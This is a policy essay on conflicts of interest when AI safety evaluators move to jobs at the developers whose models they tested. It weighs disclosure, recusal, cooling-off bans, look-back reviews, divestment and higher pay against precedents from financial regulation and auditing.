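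Some evaluators may also draw conclusions from how developers treat their own staff. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two former employees believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, though OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

The sources document that developers control access and influence publication. Nobody has documented an evaluator softening a finding to get a job, or a rival developer hiring an evaluator for having been strict. Evaluators are closer, on the features in the table, to credit analysts who might join a company they have rated than to SEC lawyers. If the resemblance holds, most evaluators would generally do careful work, and any favours would go to a particular developer, at stages such as elicitation that few other people can check.

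### The missing test

Researchers could test that prediction by studying evaluators who later joined a developer they had judged. The researchers would need to compare each evaluator's judgements of her future employer both with her colleagues' judgements of the same developer and with her own judgements of other developers.

Suppose evaluators privately grade the seriousness of each developer's safety problems from 0 to 10. One evaluator, who later joins a developer, gives that developer a 5, while her colleagues give it an average of 6, so she is one point milder than they are. She gives the other developers an average of 7, while her colleagues give them 6.5, so she is normally half a point harsher. Adding the two differences gives an estimated favour to her future employer of 1.5 points.

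This is the difference-in-differences method again, with other developers taking the place of the earlier period.

The judgements have to be comparable, so tests of dangerous capabilities would be a better place to start than METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Buck classes the tests as easy to compare across developers and the report as deliberately very hard to compare. Researchers could also record how many attempts, hours and tokens each evaluator used for elicitation, since leniency could appear in these figures before it affected any written conclusion.

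The mover and her colleagues should assess the developer at the same time and with the same access. Charnock et al. warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. If the mover worked on a favourable review and her colleagues on a later, more difficult one, she would look lenient even if she wasn't. Evaluation organisations could reduce the problem further by assigning staff to developers at random.

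These comparisons would show whether a mover was more lenient than her colleagues, but not who was right. Kalkar and colleagues suggest checking evaluators' skill by hiding proficiency tests in their routine work. Researchers could use similar tests, with a known fault in some of the material, to see whether movers missed the fault more often when they believed the material came from their future employer.

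#### What 20 movers could show

Researchers usually design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If n is the number of independent movers and the comparison group is large, the smallest effect that meets both standards is about:

(1.96 + 0.84) / √n = 2.8 / √n

With 20 movers, the result is 2.8/√20, or 0.63 standard deviations of their favour scores. The standard deviation measures how widely those scores vary.

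Chance alone would give the average of 20 scores a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22. To keep false alarms to 5%, researchers would count only an average more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.44, from zero. If the true effect were exactly 0.44, about half of such studies would fall short of that threshold. For 80% to pass it, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which brings it to 0.63.

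An effect of that size would be large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average mover would have to be more lenient towards her future employer than about 74% of comparable evaluators. The average favour among corporate credit analysts was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need 784 movers to detect an effect that small.

With only 20 movers, a study would have about a 7% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1. If it reported significant leniency, its estimate would be at least 0.44, more than four times the true effect. A finding of no significant effect would be only weak evidence against leniency, because the study would usually miss leniency as large as that found among credit analysts.

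Subtracting one imprecise judgement from another also adds noise. If each mover had judged her future employer and one other developer once each, with independent errors of the same typical size, the smallest detectable favour towards the future employer would be about 0.89 standard deviations of a single judgement. More judgements per mover would reduce this noise but wouldn't increase the number of movers.

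Even 20 testers who had moved to a developer they had judged would be hard to find. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. As an invented example, if all the evaluation organisations together employed 150 testers and 5% of them made such a move each year, there would be 7.5 movers a year. At that rate, researchers would have 20 in less than three years but would need more than a century to reach 784.

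#### Why team authorship makes it worse

Evaluators often publish as a team, so a report contains one joint judgement. If researchers gave everyone on the team the same score, as the SEC study did with lawyers on the same case, they couldn't tell whether an evaluator who moved to a developer had been more lenient than her colleagues. They would have to compare whole reports instead, and one person's leniency would have less effect on a report written by a team.

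Suppose the mover is one of five people with equal influence on a report. If she softens her judgement by one standard deviation, the report softens by only a fifth of that. If the five judge independently, averaging their opinions also removes some random error, and she would have to soften her judgement by 1.4 standard deviations for a study of 20 such reports to have 80% power to detect it. If the five discuss everything and share the same errors, averaging removes none of the error, and she would have to soften her judgement by about 3.1 standard deviations.

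Movers who work in teams can also provide fewer independent results. If the 20 movers came from four teams of five and each team made one joint judgement, researchers would have only four. The formula would then give 2.8/√4, or 1.4, which is still optimistic for such a small sample.

Evaluation organisations could avoid much of this by having each person record a private grade before the team discusses a model or the developer sees a draft. They would also need to record who worked on what. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for evaluation reports that includes the auditors' identity. Organisations could share the records with outside researchers and replace names with codes, though the codes might not conceal people's identities in organisations this small.

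An experiment could produce an answer without waiting for evaluators to change jobs. Researchers could ask evaluators privately which developers they would like to work for, then give them invented but realistic test results to grade, with developers' names assigned at random. With 100 participants who each graded results for a company they wanted to join and for one they did not, the experiment could detect an effect as small as 0.28 standard deviations of the difference between the two grades. Grading invented results leniently would not help anyone get a job, so the experiment would be better at detecting unconscious sympathy than deliberate favours.

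## Rules on moving between evaluators and developers

Some rules on job moves change what an evaluator can gain while she is still testing models, while others only limit what she can do for her new employer after she leaves. Bans on lobbying former colleagues, for example, do little about a favour she has already done. American and British law have both kinds of rule, but AI evaluators have published few rules of their own about later jobs.

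### Disclosing job talks

The simplest rule requires an evaluator to tell her employer as soon as she starts discussing a job with a developer. The employer can then take her off that developer's tests or ask a colleague to check her work, which makes it riskier for her to do the developer a favour when she has the most reason to.

In the United States, the STOCK Act of 2012 requires officials who file public financial disclosures to notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private-sector job. Most junior staff don't file those disclosures, so a similar rule at a testing institute could miss many of the people who run the tests.

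Anyone can avoid such a rule by waiting until after she leaves to discuss jobs. According to a newspaper account quoted in POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, law firms and financial companies began calling Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, when he left the agency, and six months later he took a job at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis for more than $5 million a year. An official in his position could have expected such calls for years without having any talks to disclose. Khuzami denied that he had gone easy on anyone and pointed to his division's record number of cases.

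Disclosure does little harm to recruitment, but it can be awkward for the researcher. If she tells her manager about an interview, she may lose interesting work over an offer that never comes. She is more likely to be honest if she can tell an ethics officer who doesn't decide her pay or promotion. She also needs to know what to disclose. Under American ethics rules, an official is seeking employment if she sends a CV or doesn't turn down an unsolicited approach. Without such a definition, an evaluator could decide for herself that dinner with a developer's head of safety didn't count as a job talk.

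An evaluation organisation can also disclose the conflict to its readers. Reuters reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for developers and assessors to disclose conflicts. But if a report disclosed only that one of its six authors had been negotiating with the developer, readers would not know which findings to doubt, and colleagues could probably guess who the author was.

### Recusal

A US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids federal officials to take a substantial personal part in matters that affect their own finances or those of any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. Related ethics rules require recusal earlier, from an official's first application. An official who sends an unsolicited CV and hears nothing for two months can resume work on matters affecting that company.

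A CAISI tester who applied to Anthropic would therefore have to stop testing Anthropic's models, but could continue to test OpenAI's. This prevents her from favouring Anthropic in the last months before a move, when some credit analysts became more generous to their future employers. But if she tested a model from January to June and applied for the job in July, her recusal would begin too late to affect that work.

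A developer could use recusal rules to remove a strict evaluator by approaching her about a job in the middle of a test, since she would have to step aside if she considered it. If the rules let her refuse at once and continue the test, this tactic works only if the job tempts her.

Recusal is easy for an organisation with many interchangeable staff, but evaluation teams are small. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes a METR team of six that began work inside Anthropic in October 2026. If two of them had to step aside, the team would lose a third of its staff. METR couldn't quietly ask other colleagues to help, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team, so it could delay or refuse a replacement.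 An evaluator with a deadline might then be tempted to dismiss a conflict as too small to matter.

Recusal is also less convincing for leaders. Khuzami came to the SEC from Deutsche Bank, which had paid him nearly $4 million in his final three years there, and he recused himself from matters that could affect the bank. Critics quoted by POGO objected that the staff who handled those matters still reported to him and could hardly pursue evidence that might implicate their boss.

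The head of an evaluation organisation would have the same difficulty if she were discussing a job with a developer. Stepping aside would help only if someone else approved the report and she had no say over the careers of the people who wrote it.

### Matt Clifford's five days in two posts

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic illustrates a further limit of recusal. Clifford, a government adviser rather than an evaluator, wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its dealings with governments outside North America, and said he would continue to chair ARIA.

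According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), a government department had already reviewed the overlap between Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic and approved measures to manage it when senior MPs objected. Clifford then announced that he would leave ARIA five days after he had joined Anthropic. The Guardian reported that he had been forced out. Clifford said he chose to leave because he had finished his first full term and did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. MPs then asked for the department's assessments.

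Clifford's new job was to deal with governments, including the one that funds ARIA. Even if he had recused himself whenever ARIA discussed a project that mattered to Anthropic, ministers would still have met him both as the chair of their own agency and as Anthropic's representative.

The approved measures may have been sensible, but MPs who hadn't seen the assessments couldn't tell, and the department had little public evidence to offer them. An evaluator that relied on recusal in a prominent case could avoid some of this by publishing at the start which work the person has given up, who will do it instead, and when the recusal ends.

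### Cooling-off periods

Some cooling-off rules forbid contact with former colleagues, and others forbid taking the job. The main American law for officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts contact. A former official may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which she took a substantial personal part. For two years, she also may not do so on specific matters that were under her responsibility in her last year in government. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on behalf of a client or employer. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used this one-year ban to study federal salaries.

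These rules didn't prevent Elizabeth Kelly from moving from the US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic, because the law doesn't forbid officials to work for a company they dealt with or to give a new employer what POGO, writing about Khuzami, called "behind-the-scenes" advice. The law also exempts communications that only provide scientific or technological information, if the agency has approved the procedure. A former CAISI tester might use that exemption to discuss a developer's test results with her old colleagues.

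Bans on contact therefore mainly reduce the influence of former staff. They affect favours that staff do before leaving only if their next employer was going to pay for that influence, as may have been true for some of the SEC lawyers whom the 2014 ban affected.

American bank supervisors face a stricter rule. If someone serves as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of her last twelve months in the job, federal law bars her from working for that bank for a year after she leaves. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic itself compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Press accounts of the arrangement mention no such waiting period before Anthropic could hire one of the six researchers.

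#### Which jobs a ban should cover

Whether a ban helps depends on which employers it covers. In the earlier example with four developers, an evaluator who wrote a strict report lost 6 points at the developer she judged and gained 1 point at each of the three rivals. If she expects to work for four more years and values each year at a developer equally, a one-year wait removes a quarter of a job's value and a two-year wait removes half.

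| Ban | Loss at the judged developer | Total gain at rivals | What helps her career |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | Leniency, by 3 points |
| One year, judged developer only | 4.5 | 3 | Leniency, by 1.5 points |
| Two years, judged developer only | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Two years, all developers | 3 | 1.5 | Leniency, by 1.5 points |
| Two years, rivals only | 6 | 1.5 | Leniency, by 4.5 points |

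The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A ban on joining any developer shrinks an evaluator's rewards for strictness and leniency in the same proportion, so she has less at stake, but the same choice is still better for her career. A ban on joining only the developer she evaluated still lets its rivals reward good work by hiring her.

The worst rule in the table would ban evaluators from joining the host company's rivals but leave the host company free to hire them. An evaluator's only likely employer would then be the company she was judging. Developers might find this rule attractive, given the worries about trade secrets that Reuters described.

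A ban limited to the evaluated developer is difficult to apply at an organisation such as METR, which has assessed most of the leading companies. It works better if it covers only the developers whose models the individual researcher tested. A researcher who had tested models from two of five developers could then move to any of the other three without waiting. METR already keeps its evaluations separate, so it should know who worked on each one.

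Evaluators and developers can also get around a hiring ban. A developer could hire the evaluator through a contractor, agree on the job privately and announce it a year later, or pay her as a consultant while the ban lasts. It could buy the evaluation company, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire. An effective rule would have to cover consultancy, acquisitions and promises of future work.

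#### Restricting the auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, imposes a cooling-off rule on audit firms. Under section 206, a firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent post worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The former auditor commits no offence by taking the job, but the company must find another audit firm.

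This rule mainly addresses the risk that auditors will trust a former colleague who now prepares the accounts. It also gives a company a reason to delay a job offer, because changing auditors is expensive. It covers only a few senior posts, so a junior auditor can become an ordinary accountant at a client without affecting the audit.

The rule could backfire if it were copied directly into AI evaluation. A developer that disliked METR could disqualify it for a year by offering one of its researchers a senior safety job. Companies that need an audit can choose another audit firm, but very few organisations can do METR's work. A developer with no legal duty to find a replacement might go without an evaluator. The rule would make more sense under a law that required evaluations, especially if a public body chose the replacement.

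#### The British rules

AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Business Appointment Rules apply to them. For up to two years after leaving, officials may have to seek permission before taking an outside job. Those below the senior grades need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. An AISI researcher who had tested several companies' models and wanted to join one of them would probably meet both conditions.

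The government can approve the move, require a waiting period or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying. This lets it treat a junior engineer differently from a director. However, someone considering a job at AISI can't know how long she might have to wait when she leaves, and a cautious candidate may assume the longest possible wait.

In October 2025 the government abolished the committee that advised on the most senior moves. Its work on top officials went to the Civil Service Commission, and its work on former ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. Departments still decide most other cases. The government also said it would ask former ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance money. That does little about a researcher who ignores a condition after leaving, because breaking these rules, unlike the American ones, is not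 a crime.

#### Private evaluators in California

Private evaluators would find it hard to ban their staff from moving to developers by contract. METR is based in California, where state law voids most agreements that stop a person from taking another job. A developer could promise METR not to hire its staff, but such promises can raise problems under the same law and competition law.

A legislature could impose the restriction instead. Illinois's annual audits will take place under SB 315, and two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, proposed state schemes for AI auditors and for independent bodies that certify AI models. If auditors had to register, one who broke a cooling-off rule could lose the right to practise. That penalty would be stronger than anything METR could put in an employment contract. The rule would also apply to all registered auditors, so none would lose recruits to a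 less strict competitor.

### Look-back reviews

A look-back review leaves the evaluator free to move, but makes it more likely that someone will notice if she did her future employer a favour. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced these reviews as a requirement for credit rating agencies. If an analyst leaves to work for a company she helped to rate, or for the issuer, underwriter or sponsor of a security she helped to rate, the agency must examine her part in rating decisions from the preceding year. It must decide whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and revise the rating if necessary. Agencies must also report certain moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports.

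An AI evaluator could do the same when a developer hired one of its testers. Two colleagues who had not worked on the developer's models would review the transcripts, scoring decisions and drafts. They would look for tests the tester had stopped early, cheating by the model that she had overlooked, and warnings that became milder between drafts. If the model was public, they could repeat the most important tests with a larger budget. They would then confirm or correct the report.

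Even a small increase in the risk of discovery can matter. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 1% to 2% made strictness the better choice, whereas a two-year ban on joining the judged developer only made the two choices equal. The odds for real evaluators are unknown, and a review that rarely found anything would not deter anyone.

Correcting a lenient report deters evaluators only if the correction also harms the person responsible. By the time the review ends, she already has the job at the developer, which may not mind that she was lenient. Publishing the findings would be a stronger deterrent because other researchers would learn what she had done. But a public accusation needs strong evidence, and most signs of leniency have an innocent explanation. For example, an evaluator may have stopped a test early because the money had run out.

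Weak elicitation is the hardest kind of leniency to find afterwards, because the records contain only the tests that someone ran. Reviewers can notice that the mover used half the usual number of attempts, but not that she thought of a better method and kept it to herself. The one-year window also misses favours from two years earlier. She could also avoid the rule by spending time at a university between the two jobs, unless it covered indirect moves.

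An evaluation organisation that reviews a former employee's work has reasons to find nothing wrong. If METR discovered that a former employee had softened a report, the discovery would embarrass METR and might upset a developer whose cooperation it needed. A second evaluation organisation could do the review more credibly, but it would need the developer's permission to see confidential material. Developers could grant that permission in the original contract, before anyone knew who would leave or what a reviewer might find.

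### Selling shares

Divestment removes an evaluator's existing financial stake in a developer but doesn't address the prospect of a future job there. It matters most for people who come from developers. Section 208 covers shares as well as job negotiations, so a federal official who owns a significant stake in a developer normally has to sell it or step aside from matters that affect the company. Officials who must sell to comply can apply for a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in approved investments such as diversified funds. Staff of private evaluators can't postpone the tax this way, and a large bill could deter someone with several million dollars in shares from joining one.

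Apollo Research instead requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to recuse themselves from its evaluation. A signed job offer that included shares might count as a financial interest, though an informal conversation probably would not. Apollo also refuses miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

An evaluator can comply with a divestment rule and keep much of the same financial exposure. She can sell her OpenAI shares and buy a fund that invests heavily in AI companies, or her husband may keep his own shares. Private companies also restrict sales of their shares, as Beth Barnes found with OpenAI.

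Someone who expects to return to a developer may also expect to receive new shares there, and selling her old ones would not change that. If the old shares had risen a lot in price, selling them might even remind her how much another few years at the company could be worth.

### Paying evaluators more

Paying evaluators more reduces what they gain by moving to a developer. Suppose a job at the developer an evaluator is judging would be worth $500,000 more to her than staying, and a soft report would raise her chance of getting such a job by 3 percentage points. The soft report is then worth an expected $15,000 to her. If her current employer raises her pay by a total of $300,000 over the time she would have spent at the developer, the difference falls to $200,000 and the expected value of a soft report falls to $6,000. She still has a financial incentive to write one, but a smaller one.

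Higher pay is the only remedy here that clearly helps recruitment. It could also keep the able people who, in Bond and Glode's model, leave regulators when the industry booms. METR already advertises salaries it calls competitive with those at the top AI labs. Paying each of the 25 technical staff on METR's website another $200,000 would cost $5 million a year, which donors might be able to afford. A government institute would find this much harder, because ministers would have to explain why a tester earned several times as much as a senior doctor.

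If evaluators raise pay, developers can respond by raising their own offers, particularly to the few people they most want. Higher pay at evaluators also doesn't change the other attractions of working for a developer, such as influence over how companies build their models. The money for raises has to come from a source independent of developers, because otherwise the evaluator would replace one reason for leniency with another.

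### What binds AI evaluators now

| Evaluator | Job talks | Jobs afterwards | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | General civil-service duty to avoid and declare conflicts | May need permission, with a possible wait or conditions | Duty to declare relevant interests |
| CAISI | Recusal under section 208 | Limits on contact with the government, not on the job | Recusal or sale under section 208 |
| METR | General promise to mitigate conflicts or disclose them | No specific rule in its public summary | Same general promise |
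| Apollo Research | Not mentioned in its public summary | Not mentioned | Recusal from evaluating that company |

The two government institutes have the more developed rules because they inherited them from the rest of the civil service. These rules cover most of the situations that worry critics, although legislators did not write them for AI testing. For example, a CAISI tester who negotiates for a job with a developer while evaluating its model may be committing a crime.

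METR's public summary makes a more general commitment to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain in the relevant report. That is broad enough to cover job talks, though the summary doesn't mention them. METR's candid account of how its relationships with companies affected its *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that it takes disclosure seriously. Outsiders could more easily hold it to the same standard on hiring if the summary specified when staff must report being approached about a job.

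#### The developers' promises

Developers have said much more about access, publication and money than about hiring. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. NPR adds that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

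Anthropic's terms for its embedded evaluators are the most detailed. According to Clubic, evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, and can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. UA.News describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. None of the reported terms covers whether Anthropic may hire an evaluator during or after an assessment.

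The gap matters more for embedded work than for ordinary testing. Six evaluators with desks at Anthropic, whom its employees are supposed to treat much like colleagues, will get to know its managers well. Reuters reports that developers have also discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work. Whatever the purpose, this would let a developer assess potential hires over several months. The developer could favor the most skilled evaluators, but it would also see which ones were inconveniently persistent.

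Evaluators have focused on business ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of them argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Such a firm has a much larger and more certain interest in pleasing Anthropic than an employee who might apply for a job there. A strict rule on job moves would be of little use while the firm kept such a contract.

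Developers could add a few lines on hiring to the same agreements, promising not to approach members of an embedded team until the final report is out, to tell the evaluation organisation about any application, and to cooperate with a look-back review after any hire. thezvi notes that OpenAI's first agreements are short pilots, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. A promise not to recruit for that long would place almost no burden on a developer.

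### Would bans drain the talent pool?

The main objection to job bans is that few people can do this work, and a ban would make it less attractive to them. Barnes has said that METR lacks talent more than money. A ban would most affect people with recent experience inside a developer, since they are the most likely to want to go back. A researcher at Google DeepMind might spend two years at AISI if she could return straight afterwards, but refuse if she had to wait another year. AISI would then lose her skills to prevent a favour to DeepMind that she might never have done.

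Bans could also remove one of evaluators' reasons to do good work. The prospect of a banking job made analysts at Moody's more accurate, and that effect may have faded after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rules on such moves. If AI evaluators respond the same way, a general ban would make them work less hard as well as deter some recruits.

Employers can soften a ban by paying people while they wait. Suppose three researchers, each earning $350,000, leave an evaluator every year for developers they have judged. Paying all three for a year off would cost $1.05 million. A look-back review that took two colleagues two weeks per researcher would require 12 weeks of work in total, worth about $81,000 at the same salary. The review would cost nothing in a year when nobody left, whereas a ban can put off recruits even if none of them would ever have moved.

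Recusal and look-back reviews are less burdensome than a ban, but they are also weaker. Recusal starts only when an evaluator admits that she is interested in a job, and a review can find only what is in the records. For most testers that trade-off seems reasonable, because there is little evidence of actual favours in AI evaluation and the skills are scarce. It is less reasonable for someone who leads an embedded assessment, because she has wide discretion, works closely with one likely employer, and may write the only independent account of what happens inside the company. A one-year ban on joining that developer, modelled on the rule for senior bank examiners, would affect perhaps a handful of people a year and leave every other employer open to them.

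Evaluation organisations can prepare for look-back reviews without waiting for a law. They have to start before anyone leaves, because a reviewer can't recover private grades or test budgets that nobody recorded.
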